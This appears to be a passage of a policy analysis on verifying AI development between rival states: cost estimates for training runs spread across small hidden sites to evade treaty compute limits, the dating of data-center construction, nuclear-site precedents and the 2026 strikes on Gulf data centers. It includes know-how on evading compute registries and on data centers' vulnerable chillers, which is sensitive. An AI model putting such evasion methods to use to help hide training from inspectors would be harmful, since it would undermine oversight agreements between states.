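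Rahman estimates that a network could exceed the proposed treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations with about $1.6 million of hardware. Reaching 10²⁵, a threshold in the European Union's AI law, would cost about $31 million, roughly three times as much as using one data center. Reaching 10²⁶, the threshold in a California law, would cost about $3.8 billion and require thousands of sites.

The simulated networks are much less impressive as a way to train frontier models. Each small cluster can hold only a model of limited size, so the developer has to keep training it well past the point where a larger model would make better use of the computing. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion network would produce a model about as good as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a single data center. That is roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023, although newer methods would get more out of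 the same computing. Rahman nevertheless concludes that such networks could produce models as capable as today's frontier ones, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

The exact numbers are also uncertain. Rahman fitted the penalties to experiments with at most 16 copies of fairly small models, and the simulator applies them to up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the estimates mostly pessimistic about the evader's methods, but acknowledges generous assumptions about the supply of training text and the evader's willingness to run for years. The finding that a network could cross the treaty's limit seems solid, but the estimated cost of a run near 10²⁶ operations could be far off.

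### The memory limit

The loophole works partly because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them could stay under a limit on speed and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s can. MIRI therefore proposes that owners also register any cluster with more high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, than the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s.

The change would shrink the largest model that one unregistered cluster could hold from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. MIRI says this would nearly double an evader's cost and require five times as many sites. Rahman's full study, published a month later, puts the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ operations, but gives the same fivefold increase in sites.

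Cost would not deter a state in either case, since 50% more than $31 million is trivial for a government. The number of sites matters more for detection, because each additional site needs a location, equipment and visits from technicians, which makes it more likely that someone will report the network or an inspector will find it.

### What rivals could do without a treaty

MIRI thinks that chip tracking, whistleblowers and surprise inspections together would make it highly unlikely that an evader could keep such a network secret. That conclusion assumes a treaty under which the United States and China locate nearly all existing chips at the start and let each other's inspectors in. Rivals watching each other without an agreement have far fewer ways to detect a hidden network.

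The table gives Rahman's ratings of each measure against private groups and against states. The last column is an inference from what each measure requires.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Available without a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips with location checks | High | Medium | Partly, for exported chips |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Partly, by recruiting informants |
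| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | No |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Partly, by spying |

Even with a treaty, Rahman rates none of these measures above medium against a state. Traffic monitoring does poorly because most traffic is encrypted and small sites would not need unusual amounts of it. Without a duty to register, an undeclared cluster found by a foreign spy would also be much weaker evidence, because companies and universities own 16 chips, or even 5,000, for ordinary reasons.

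The newest training methods would also make a dispersed program harder to stop after a rival had found part of it. Douillard, Rush and colleagues designed theirs so that the remaining sites carry on when one fails, and the failed site catches up when it returns. They wanted protection against broken chips, but Rahman points out that the same feature would let a secret run survive the loss of some sites, and recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites at once. This feature would also make the sabotage that MAIM threatens less effective. If a rival found and disabled three of 20 sites, the other 17 could probably continue the run at about 85% of its former speed.

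## Whether construction gives distinct dates and enough warning

Nobody has yet trained a frontier model across small hidden sites, and companies are still building large campuses that outsiders can photograph from the start of construction. For this construction to provide useful milestones, a government would have to be able to date it clearly, and early enough to act.

### From cleared land to full capacity

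For each site, Epoch AI dates the start of construction, the first operation, and when facility power reaches 1 GW. The table adds the stages in between, with lead times from sites described earlier. The Ajman figures depend on Khazna's planned opening date of December 2026.

| Stage | What it predicts | Time before first operation | Can the builder reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Someone has a site, but its final size is unclear | 8 months (Colossus 2) to 29 months (Omaha) | Easily, by leaving the land empty |
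| Foundations and steel | Floor area and number of buildings | 16 to 20 months (Ajman) | Yes, at the cost of materials and contracts |
| Roof | An opening in roughly half a year to a year | 5 to 13 months | Yes, the shell can stand empty |
| Cooling and substation | Power capacity, and so a limit on computing | 6 weeks (Colossus 2) to 5 months (Omaha) | Partly, since owners can move chillers |
| First operation | Some chips are running | None | Yes, by switching off or changing tenants |
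| Full capacity | The largest training run the site could do | Months or years after first operation | Yes, in the same ways |

These lead times overlap so much that an analyst can't tell from one stage when the site will open. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation and postpones the date if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. At Ajman the roof was well advanced more than a year before the planned opening. SynMax, which sells completion estimates, finds that their spread shrinks by only 15% once the first structure appears on cleared land.

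Companies also differ on whether a site becomes "operational" when the power is on or when the chips are working. For the record-setting sites, Epoch AI thinks its opening dates are right to within three months about 80% of the time. For other sites it allows six months.

Some sites skip the early stages of construction. At Colossus 2, xAI cleared land next to an existing building, so an observer had no foundations, steel or roof to date for the first hall. This probably helps explain why the site was running in under eight months. Colossus 1 took 122 days, according to OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2*. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio is even harder to date. GlobeSt, a property news site, reports that it began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to frontier AI in early 2025. GlobeSt also reports that its power was due to rise from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. A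 rival could therefore claim either nine years' warning or under two, depending on whether it counts from 2017 or 2025.

Requests for grid power could give warning before any ground is cleared. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor reports that building a data center's shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, while the average wait for a grid connection is four years. But a request costs little compared with a building, and some developers ask for power without firm plans to build. SemiAnalysis describes a large oversupply of early-stage projects, and argues that almost all the capacity in one widely quoted estimate of delays and cancellations had never reached construction. Builders in a hurry can also avoid the queue, so it gives the longest warning about those who are least rushed. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use their own gas plants, according to Epoch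 AI.

Most of the spending also comes late. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networking account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt of IT power. An owner who has finished the buildings, cooling and substations has therefore spent less than a third of the total. The largest commitment, buying and installing the chips, isn't visible in satellite images.

### Sudden halts and sudden hurry

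A halt in construction can mean little, as it did at Fairwater, Microsoft's site in Wisconsin. In January 2025 Microsoft paused preliminary work on the land for later phases, then restarted it, then paused it again by March, according to Wisconsin Public Radio (2025). Work on the first phase continued throughout. An analyst abroad with only satellite images would have seen machines stop, start and stop again, and might have suspected money trouble, a government order, or a move to a secret site.

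Microsoft gave a more ordinary reason for the pause. In a statement reported by Data Center Dynamics, it said it was evaluating the project's scope and recent changes in technology, which might affect the design. According to Global Construction Review's *Microsoft green lights second phase of “world’s most powerful AI” data centre*, the company later committed another $4 billion to the site. Epoch AI now projects 2,263 MW of IT power there by the second quarter of 2028, about six times the present figure. The pause was therefore a poor indicator of how much Microsoft planned to build.

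At Abilene, OpenAI dropped its planned expansion and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. A satellite image of the construction would not have shown this change in who would use the computing power.

Unusually fast construction is no better as evidence. A state rushing toward superintelligence would presumably build quickly, but the fastest large builds on record are xAI's, and xAI was trying to catch up with its commercial competitors. A halt or rush at many sites in the same month would be stronger evidence, though a financial crash could also stop many builders at once.

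### Is one gigawatt a focal point?

Rivals that don't trust each other enough to negotiate a red line might still settle on one without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling described how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two had no way to arrange it. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is a better choice than 11:40 only because each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*.

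He thought limits in war work similarly. Both sides can recognize "no gas" as a line without discussing it, but "some gas" leaves them guessing how much, where and against whom.

One gigawatt has some of the qualities of a focal point. It is a round number, Epoch AI tracks when each site reaches it, and Elon Musk boasted about it in January 2026, claiming that Colossus 2 had got there first. But it is a limit on amount, like allowing "some gas" rather than none, and it has several problems.

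A gigawatt of facility power and a gigawatt of IT power are different milestones. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of facility power in the spring of 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that its IT power was still 946 MW in mid-June. If a state announced a red line at "one gigawatt" and a rival used the other measure, the two could date the crossing months apart.

Observers also disagree about which site reached 1 GW first. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, notes that Epoch AI ranked Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

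The crossings are also close together. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Amazon, xAI, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI were each due to use or build one. Five more Stargate sites, all planned at more than 1 GW, started construction between mid-2025 and early 2026. A rival that planned to respond to the first crossing would soon have had to respond to the others too, or explain why it did not.

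Sites also grow one building at a time. At Abilene, each building uses about 147 MW of facility power, so the seventh of eight takes the campus past 1 GW. That building looks just like the sixth, which makes this another example of the "salami slicing problem".

Finally, a common limit in gigawatts would allow a US site like Colossus 2 about two and a half times as much computing as a Chinese site like Horinger, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt.

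A threshold set at twice the current record for IT power at a single site would probably be ordinary within a couple of years, because that record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. "The largest site in the world" is not a clear threshold either. Between December 2025 and May 2026, by Epoch AI's dates, the record for computing capacity passed between New Carlisle and Prometheus three times. The changes came one or two months apart, which is less than the margin of error on each date.

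The first gigawatt AI campus in China would still stand out, because the largest that Cottier and Bye found there are far smaller. American analysts could treat it as a significant event, but China would have little reason to accept it as a red line after American companies had built gigawatt campuses of their own.

### Thresholds that depend less on size

A threshold set as a share of the world's AI computing would be more meaningful than one set in megawatts, because it would grow with the industry and better reflect the lead that rivals fear. No single building would come near such a threshold. At the end of March 2026 the largest site had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.4% of the 20.2 million that chipmakers had sold through 2025. To calculate a share, an observer would have to add up all the computing a company or country could use, including rented chips, and divide it by an uncertain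 world total.

Epoch AI gives a wide range for how much of the world's computing its database covers. A company whose mapped sites seemed to hold 10% of that computing could therefore hold anywhere from about 6.5% to 17%, even if Epoch AI had measured every site perfectly. A country could also cross the threshold without building anything, if everyone else slowed down. The most notable share is half, which American companies probably passed long ago.

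A site closed to outside customers is only weak evidence of a crash program. Such a program would want all the chips for itself, but Epoch AI already lists Meta as the only user of Prometheus and Google's AI laboratory as the only user of many Google sites. A change from open to closed would be stronger evidence, and the displaced customers might complain publicly. But it would give almost no lead time, because an owner can end a rental much faster than build a hall. The owner could also reverse the change just as quickly.

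A state takeover of a leading AI company would be rarer still, so by the test for warning indicators it would be strong evidence that something had changed. In the United States, it would probably leave a public trail of orders and lawsuits. In China, where Arnold says the leading firms already work closely with the government, a takeover might have no clear date. A government might also take control only to protect the company's models from theft, and a rival could easily mistake this for a bid for dominance.

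Ordinary businesses routinely cross the thresholds that are easiest to see from orbit. Satellites are little help in detecting the events that would be hardest to explain as ordinary business, because those happen in contracts and government orders.

### Seven doublings in two years

Even a perfectly dated milestone can come too late. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress with a *time horizon*. It gives AI models tasks that skilled people have also done, and finds the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth over a construction project is then:

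Growth in time horizon = 2^(construction time in months ÷ 3.6)

| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, whole build | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2-fold |
| Finished roof to first operation (Epoch AI's assumption) | 4.9 | 1.4 | 2.6-fold |
| Colossus 2, land clearing to first operation | 7.7 | 2.1 | 4-fold |
| A two-year build | 24 | 6.7 | 100-fold |
| Slowest site to reach 1 GW in Epoch AI's first group | 43 | 12 | 4,000-fold |

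The longest time horizon METR reported for a public model was 27 hours. If the trend held for two years, a site started today would open when models could handle tasks that take a skilled person more than a year. An analyst who saw the land being cleared would know roughly how much computing the site might hold, but could only guess what the AI running on it would be able to do.

The hundredfold figure needs care because a horizon measures how difficult a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it is not the length of time an AI can work alone. The tasks are mostly in software, with answers that a computer can check, and models do worse where judgment matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff found none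 of the AI-designed evaluations in one test useful, though the newest models had gone from clearly below the staff's standard to borderline in about a year.

The doubling time seems robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction in one test.

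A bigger doubt is whether the trend applies to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own tasks and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But even if the doubling time were twice METR's, horizons would still grow tenfold during a two-year build.

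### A jump on existing chips

Satellite images of construction give no warning of a jump in AI capabilities that requires no new construction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. METR's evaluators had unusual access, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. An analyst relying on satellite images could not have measured any of this, because a data center looks the same from above when the AI agents running in it become better researchers.

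The assessment led some forecasters to expect automated research much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A large site usually takes 18 to 30 months to build, so one started today would open between mid-2028 and mid-2029. On their forecast, companies would cross MAIM's red line in data centers that already exist or are under construction, and a government waiting for a new site as its warning would miss the crossing.

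How far such a jump could go without more chips is disputed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI that improves AI could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing. Better AI supplies more research labor, which produces better AI, but researchers also need chips for experiments. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing would stop this loop. A shortage could still slow the loop later, and some new methods may appear only when developers train at a larger scale.

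Data center construction would still give useful warning if computing power becomes the bottleneck in AI progress, because a state would need new sites to get far ahead. Otherwise, an observer could know exactly which data centers might host a jump in AI capability without knowing when it would happen.

### Poor triggers, useful forecasts

Construction can be a bad reason to act on a particular day and still be a good basis for estimating who could run the largest projects in a year or two. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 projections, only three sites would be large enough by the middle of 2028 for the training run of 2.5 million H100-equivalents described earlier:

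- a campus by the developer QTS in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million in November 2027
- Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, with 3.7 million in January 2028
- Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 4.5 million in the second quarter of 2028

All three are in the United States, and a Chinese official could have drawn up the same list more than a year before any of them was due to reach that size. The official could then have decided which sites to investigate with thermal images, diplomatic questions or an informant.

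Forecasts like these do slip. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, but the site got there a few months late. It expected Abilene to reach 1 GW in July, but in September, with six buildings delivered, the site had only about 880 MW. Fairwater's first phase came closer to its March 2026 forecast, and Epoch AI's data show the building running by mid-April. An error of a few months would be serious for a red line, but it matters much less to a government planning its own data centers or preparing for talks.

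Epoch AI also considers delays more likely than early openings, so its dates are most useful as the earliest plausible ones. A state with no giant site under construction today is unlikely to finish one within a year. It could still convert an existing building, as xAI did, or rent computing abroad, and either would give its rivals much less warning.

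## How states have reacted to construction they could see

As far as the public record shows, no state has attacked a data center to slow a rival's AI program. But governments have often found other alarming construction by satellite, and their reactions have varied widely. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor within months of getting conclusive evidence. The United States argued with the Soviet Union about a radar for six years, and bombed an Iranian enrichment plant almost 16 years after exposing it.

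### Syria's disguised reactor

American suspicions about Al Kibar, in eastern Syria, began with contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians. Intelligence officials told journalists in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) that these contacts probably dated from 1997. By 2003 analysts thought the contacts concerned nuclear work, but they didn't know where it was taking place. In 2005 they received indications that pointed to one region, searched images of it and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates.

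The images did not reveal what the building was for. Syria had covered the reactor hall with thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid its resemblance to a North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. The building had no visible cooling system or heavy power supply, and pipes carried river water to an underground tank. Older images did not help, because the only sharp ones showed a building that already looked finished.

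In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of handheld photographs of the inside and outside of the building, some taken before the outer walls went up. The photographs proved that the building held a reactor. Analysts confirmed that they showed the right building by matching its windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images.

Even then the officials believed the reactor was part of a weapons program, since they could think of no other use for it, but they had only low confidence because they had found no plant for extracting its plutonium. By early August the pump house and pipeline were complete, and Syria could have started the reactor at any time. American officials considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force. Israel thought the danger too great and bombed the building on September 6, before Syria had loaded any fuel. An attack on a running reactor could have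 scattered radioactive material.

Syria denied the allegations, and President Bashar al-Assad called the building "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. The American government said nothing in public for more than seven months because it feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate.

### A radar facing the wrong way

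In 1983 American satellites detected a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to place new early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward, so that neither could easily use them to guide interceptors over its own interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia.

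The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. An image could show where the radar stood and which way it faced, but not what it was for. The treaty limited both location and direction, so the United States had a strong case without knowing what Soviet engineers intended.

In 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, and it kept raising the issue. In September 1987 Moscow let American congressmen tour the unfinished radar, and the next month it halted construction. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that building it had violated the treaty.

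### A plant inside a mountain

Fordow is an underground uranium enrichment plant near the Iranian city of Qom. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, to a few percent for power stations and to about 90% for bombs. President Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France exposed the site on September 25, 2009, four days after Iran told the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, that it was building a second enrichment plant.

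American officials said they had watched the Iranian site for years but had waited to speak publicly because an early excavation could have had several uses. By 2009 they thought the design showed its purpose, since about 3,000 centrifuges were too few to keep a power station fuelled but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year. The IAEA held that Iran should have declared the plant when it decided to build it. Iran said it had to do so only six months before nuclear material arrived.

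Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow lay under an estimated 80 to 90 meters of rock, too deep for Israel's bombs. Around 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" in which an Israeli attack would no longer work, but nobody attacked the plant at the time. Iran stopped enriching uranium there under a 2015 agreement, resumed in 2019 after the United States had left the agreement, and was enriching to 60% by late 2022. On June 22, 2025, during an Israeli air campaign against Iran, American bombers dropped twelve bombs of more than 13 tonnes each on the site.

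### What separated the cases

| Site | Rule | Evidence of purpose | Closing window | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Kibar | Duty to declare nuclear construction | Photographs from inside | Weeks or months until startup | Israel bombed it in 2007 |
| Krasnoyarsk | Treaty limit on radar placement | Location and direction, visible from orbit | None soon | Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle it |
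| Fordow | Duty to declare, which Iran interpreted differently | Size, and later the level of enrichment | Closed early for Israel, stayed open for the United States | United States bombed it in 2025 |
| A giant AI data center | None agreed | Little that outsiders can see | Until the finished model can be copied | No known attack aimed at AI development |

In all three cases, governments knew about the construction for some time before they acted publicly. At Al Kibar and Fordow, they were waiting for evidence of what the sites were for, which images only partly provided.

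When construction broke a rule, other states could cite the violation. After Israel bombed Al Kibar, the American diplomatic cable *Syria's clandestine nuclear program* (2008) told embassies that the secret construction had violated Syria's safeguards agreement with the IAEA. At Krasnoyarsk, the rule also gave the Soviet Union a way to end the dispute, by dismantling the radar. But a violation does not authorize other states to bomb the site, and Israel did not seek authorization to bomb Al Kibar.

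The window for a safe strike also mattered, though the American decisions on Fordow suggest that it matters less to a state that can still strike later. Israel had only weeks to hit Al Kibar safely. The United States could still strike Fordow, so it was able to rely on sanctions, talks and inspections for 16 years.

The strength of the suspected state probably mattered most. Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had thousands. China in the early 1960s is a partial exception. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling its nuclear program. American satellites photographed the Lop Nur test site before the first Chinese explosion in October 1964, when the site's purpose was clear and China had no bomb to retaliate with. President Lyndon Johnson's government decided against attacking it alone. These few famous cases can't show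 how often visible construction leads to war, but the United States and China are both nuclear powers today, so Krasnoyarsk is probably a better guide to their behavior than Al Kibar.

An ordinary data center is as easy to hit while it is running as during construction, and it contains no reactor fuel to make a late attack more dangerous. A rival that wanted to stop a particular model would have until the developer finished training it and could copy it to other sites. It would therefore gain little by attacking during construction, and by waiting it could find out what the chips were doing. If the site were being buried, however, the rival might have to attack before the roof was covered or lose the chance.

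### Preventive war when investment is hidden

A standard explanation of preventive war in political science is that a state that expects its rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight now, because the rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race. They think it is especially plausible if a leading state can't commit in advance not to use AGI for domination.

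Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that when a shift in power comes from a choice, such as starting a weapons program, rather than from ordinary economic growth, peace depends on whether rivals can see the investment. If they can see it perfectly, peace follows, because the investor knows it would be attacked before it could benefit from the program and so doesn't start. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to finish it in secret, and rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro use this argument to explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the United States went to war over weapons programs that had largely ended years before.

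A simplified version with invented numbers shows how suspicion alone can lead to an attack. In the earlier example, domination by a rival was eight times as bad as a preventive war, so the worried state should attack only if it thinks the chance of a secret program is above one in eight. If it never attacked, its rival would always start a program, but then the worried state would always attack and the rival would stop. In the only stable outcome, the rival runs a program one time in eight and the worried state attacks some of the time. Because the worried state cannot tell whether the rival has a program, seven of every eight attacks hit a rival without one.

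If preventive war became half as costly, the threshold would fall to one in sixteen, and 15 of every 16 attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro conclude more generally that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that aren't arming. MAIM relies on easy sabotage to keep the standoff stable, but if rivals can't see what is being built, easy sabotage could also make them quicker to act on weak suspicions.

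Some theorists doubt that uncertainty is so dangerous. *Peaceful Uncertainty* modifies the usual models so that states have to estimate future shifts in power from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. These shifts can still cause war, but less often than in models where states know them in advance. States that keep revising their estimates of a rival's computing capacity, as Epoch AI's researchers do, more closely resemble the states in this modified model. The quality of information matters in all of these models, but they differ in how badly states behave when it is poor.

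Debs and Monteiro argue that investments are less dangerous when rivals can see them. Data centers can still be dangerous by this argument, because rivals can see the construction but not the decision they fear, which is to use the chips for a bid for dominance.

Deterrence also works only if the rival can do without the investment under threat. Syria could have done without the Al Kibar reactor, which produced no electricity. No large economy is likely to give up data centers, so a threat against all of them would probably fail. There are also far more data centers to destroy, whereas Al Kibar was a single building and destroying it ended the project there.

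### Data centers under fire in the Gulf

The 2026 war with Iran showed that a state would bomb data centers for reasons other than visible construction. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, and Iran responded with missiles and drones across the region. Amazon said that in early March, Iranian drones struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates directly, and one that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*, Associated Press). The attacks disrupted banks, payment services and ride-hailing in the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026).

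Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Iran's Fars News Agency described the Bahrain attack as deliberate and linked it to the site's support for enemy military and intelligence work. American forces run some tasks on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence work with Anthropic's Claude, but nobody has established whether the attacks affected any of them.

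More attacks followed, with different justifications:

- Channels linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as possible targets, according to an Anadolu Agency report in The Express Tribune (2026). The list included Nvidia and G42, the Emirati firm leading the country's largest AI project.
- A day after a threat against technology companies, a strike hit an Amazon cloud site in Bahrain, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The Guards called an attack on Amazon there retaliation for assassinations, Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports.
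- On April 2 the Guards said they had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's government said this was false, according to China Daily (2026).
- On July 21 the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, as Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* gives the reason as American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin.

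Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report, says Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers by early August, including one in Iran. It says Iran's Revolutionary Guards also cited Amazon's work for American military intelligence to justify the July attack. Amazon's sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

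None of these reasons concerns the development of AI. Iran was attacking infrastructure that served its enemies and their economies, and it is not competing for the lead in AI. It came closest to attacking an AI project in early April, when a Revolutionary Guards general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt campus that G42 is building near Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American companies. Tarre (2026), in *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus*, quotes him making the threat conditional on the United States carrying out its own threats against Iran's power plants. Iran was trying to protect its electricity supply, and nothing in the threat suggests that it objected to the models OpenAI might train there.

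The war is therefore weak evidence about what China or the United States would do if the other seemed close to superintelligence. It is better evidence that states already at war will treat commercial data centers as legitimate targets, whatever they thought before, and that these sites are fragile. A few cheap drones put Amazon's data centers out of service for months.

### Whether openness calms rivals or helps them aim

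An Iranian video included a map of the Stargate site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location was not public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed that the map was correct, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The equipment that lets analysts measure a data center from satellite images also makes it vulnerable to attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by Kahn, says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. An annotated image that helps an analyst judge how fast a rival is building would be nearly as useful to a targeting officer.

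Secrecy still isn't the better choice for the owner of a giant data center, who can't hide the site's location or chillers but can choose to disclose its use. The Soviet Union lost little by letting American congressmen into the Krasnoyarsk radar, which satellites had already found, and the visit came shortly before a halt in construction that helped end the dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues have something similar in mind when they cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to check that no missiles were moving into place.

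Disclosing a site's use also carries risks. If a company says which of its campuses trains its best model, it reassures a rival about the others but identifies the one to attack. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon were public, and Iran cited the company's military work as a reason for bombing it. Inspection can also confirm a rival's suspicions instead of calming them. IAEA inspectors visited Fordow for years, and in 2023 they reported finding particles of uranium there enriched to 83.7%, close to bomb grade.

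Owners who feel threatened can also hide, fortify or disperse their sites. Syria disguised its reactor. Iran told the IAEA that it had chosen the Fordow site because of threats of military attack, so threats meant to stop its program also drove part of it underground. The Emirates are now making similar plans. According to the Reuters report, which is based on six people familiar with the plans, the 5 GW campus whose first phase is Stargate UAE will probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials are considering underground halls, some inside mountains for the most sensitive data, along with missile interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

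Spreading the project out would not hide it. If the Emirates divided the 5 GW among 25 sites, each would have 200 MW, twenty times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect. The total would be harder to add up, though, and air defenses would make each site look more like a military base, which would complicate the foreign inspections that Harack and colleagues hope for. The first phase already stands near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

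Building data centers underground would hide more, but it is slow. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. Ordinary construction usually takes 18 to 30 months, so an underground site would take at least four and a half years, during which a rival could sabotage it. Using old mines and bunkers would shorten the work. Hendrycks and colleagues want an agreement against fortifying data centers, but the Emirates would have little reason to sign it because their immediate worry is Iranian drones.

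Fear of drones now gives ordinary operators a reason to build underground, which weakens one of the better warning signs. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that its rival has begun a crash program, and that such a program would bury its main site half the time. If only 2% of rivals without a program would bury a large site, finding a buried site should raise the estimate to about 74%. If fear of drones raised that 2% to 20%, the estimate would rise to only about 22%.
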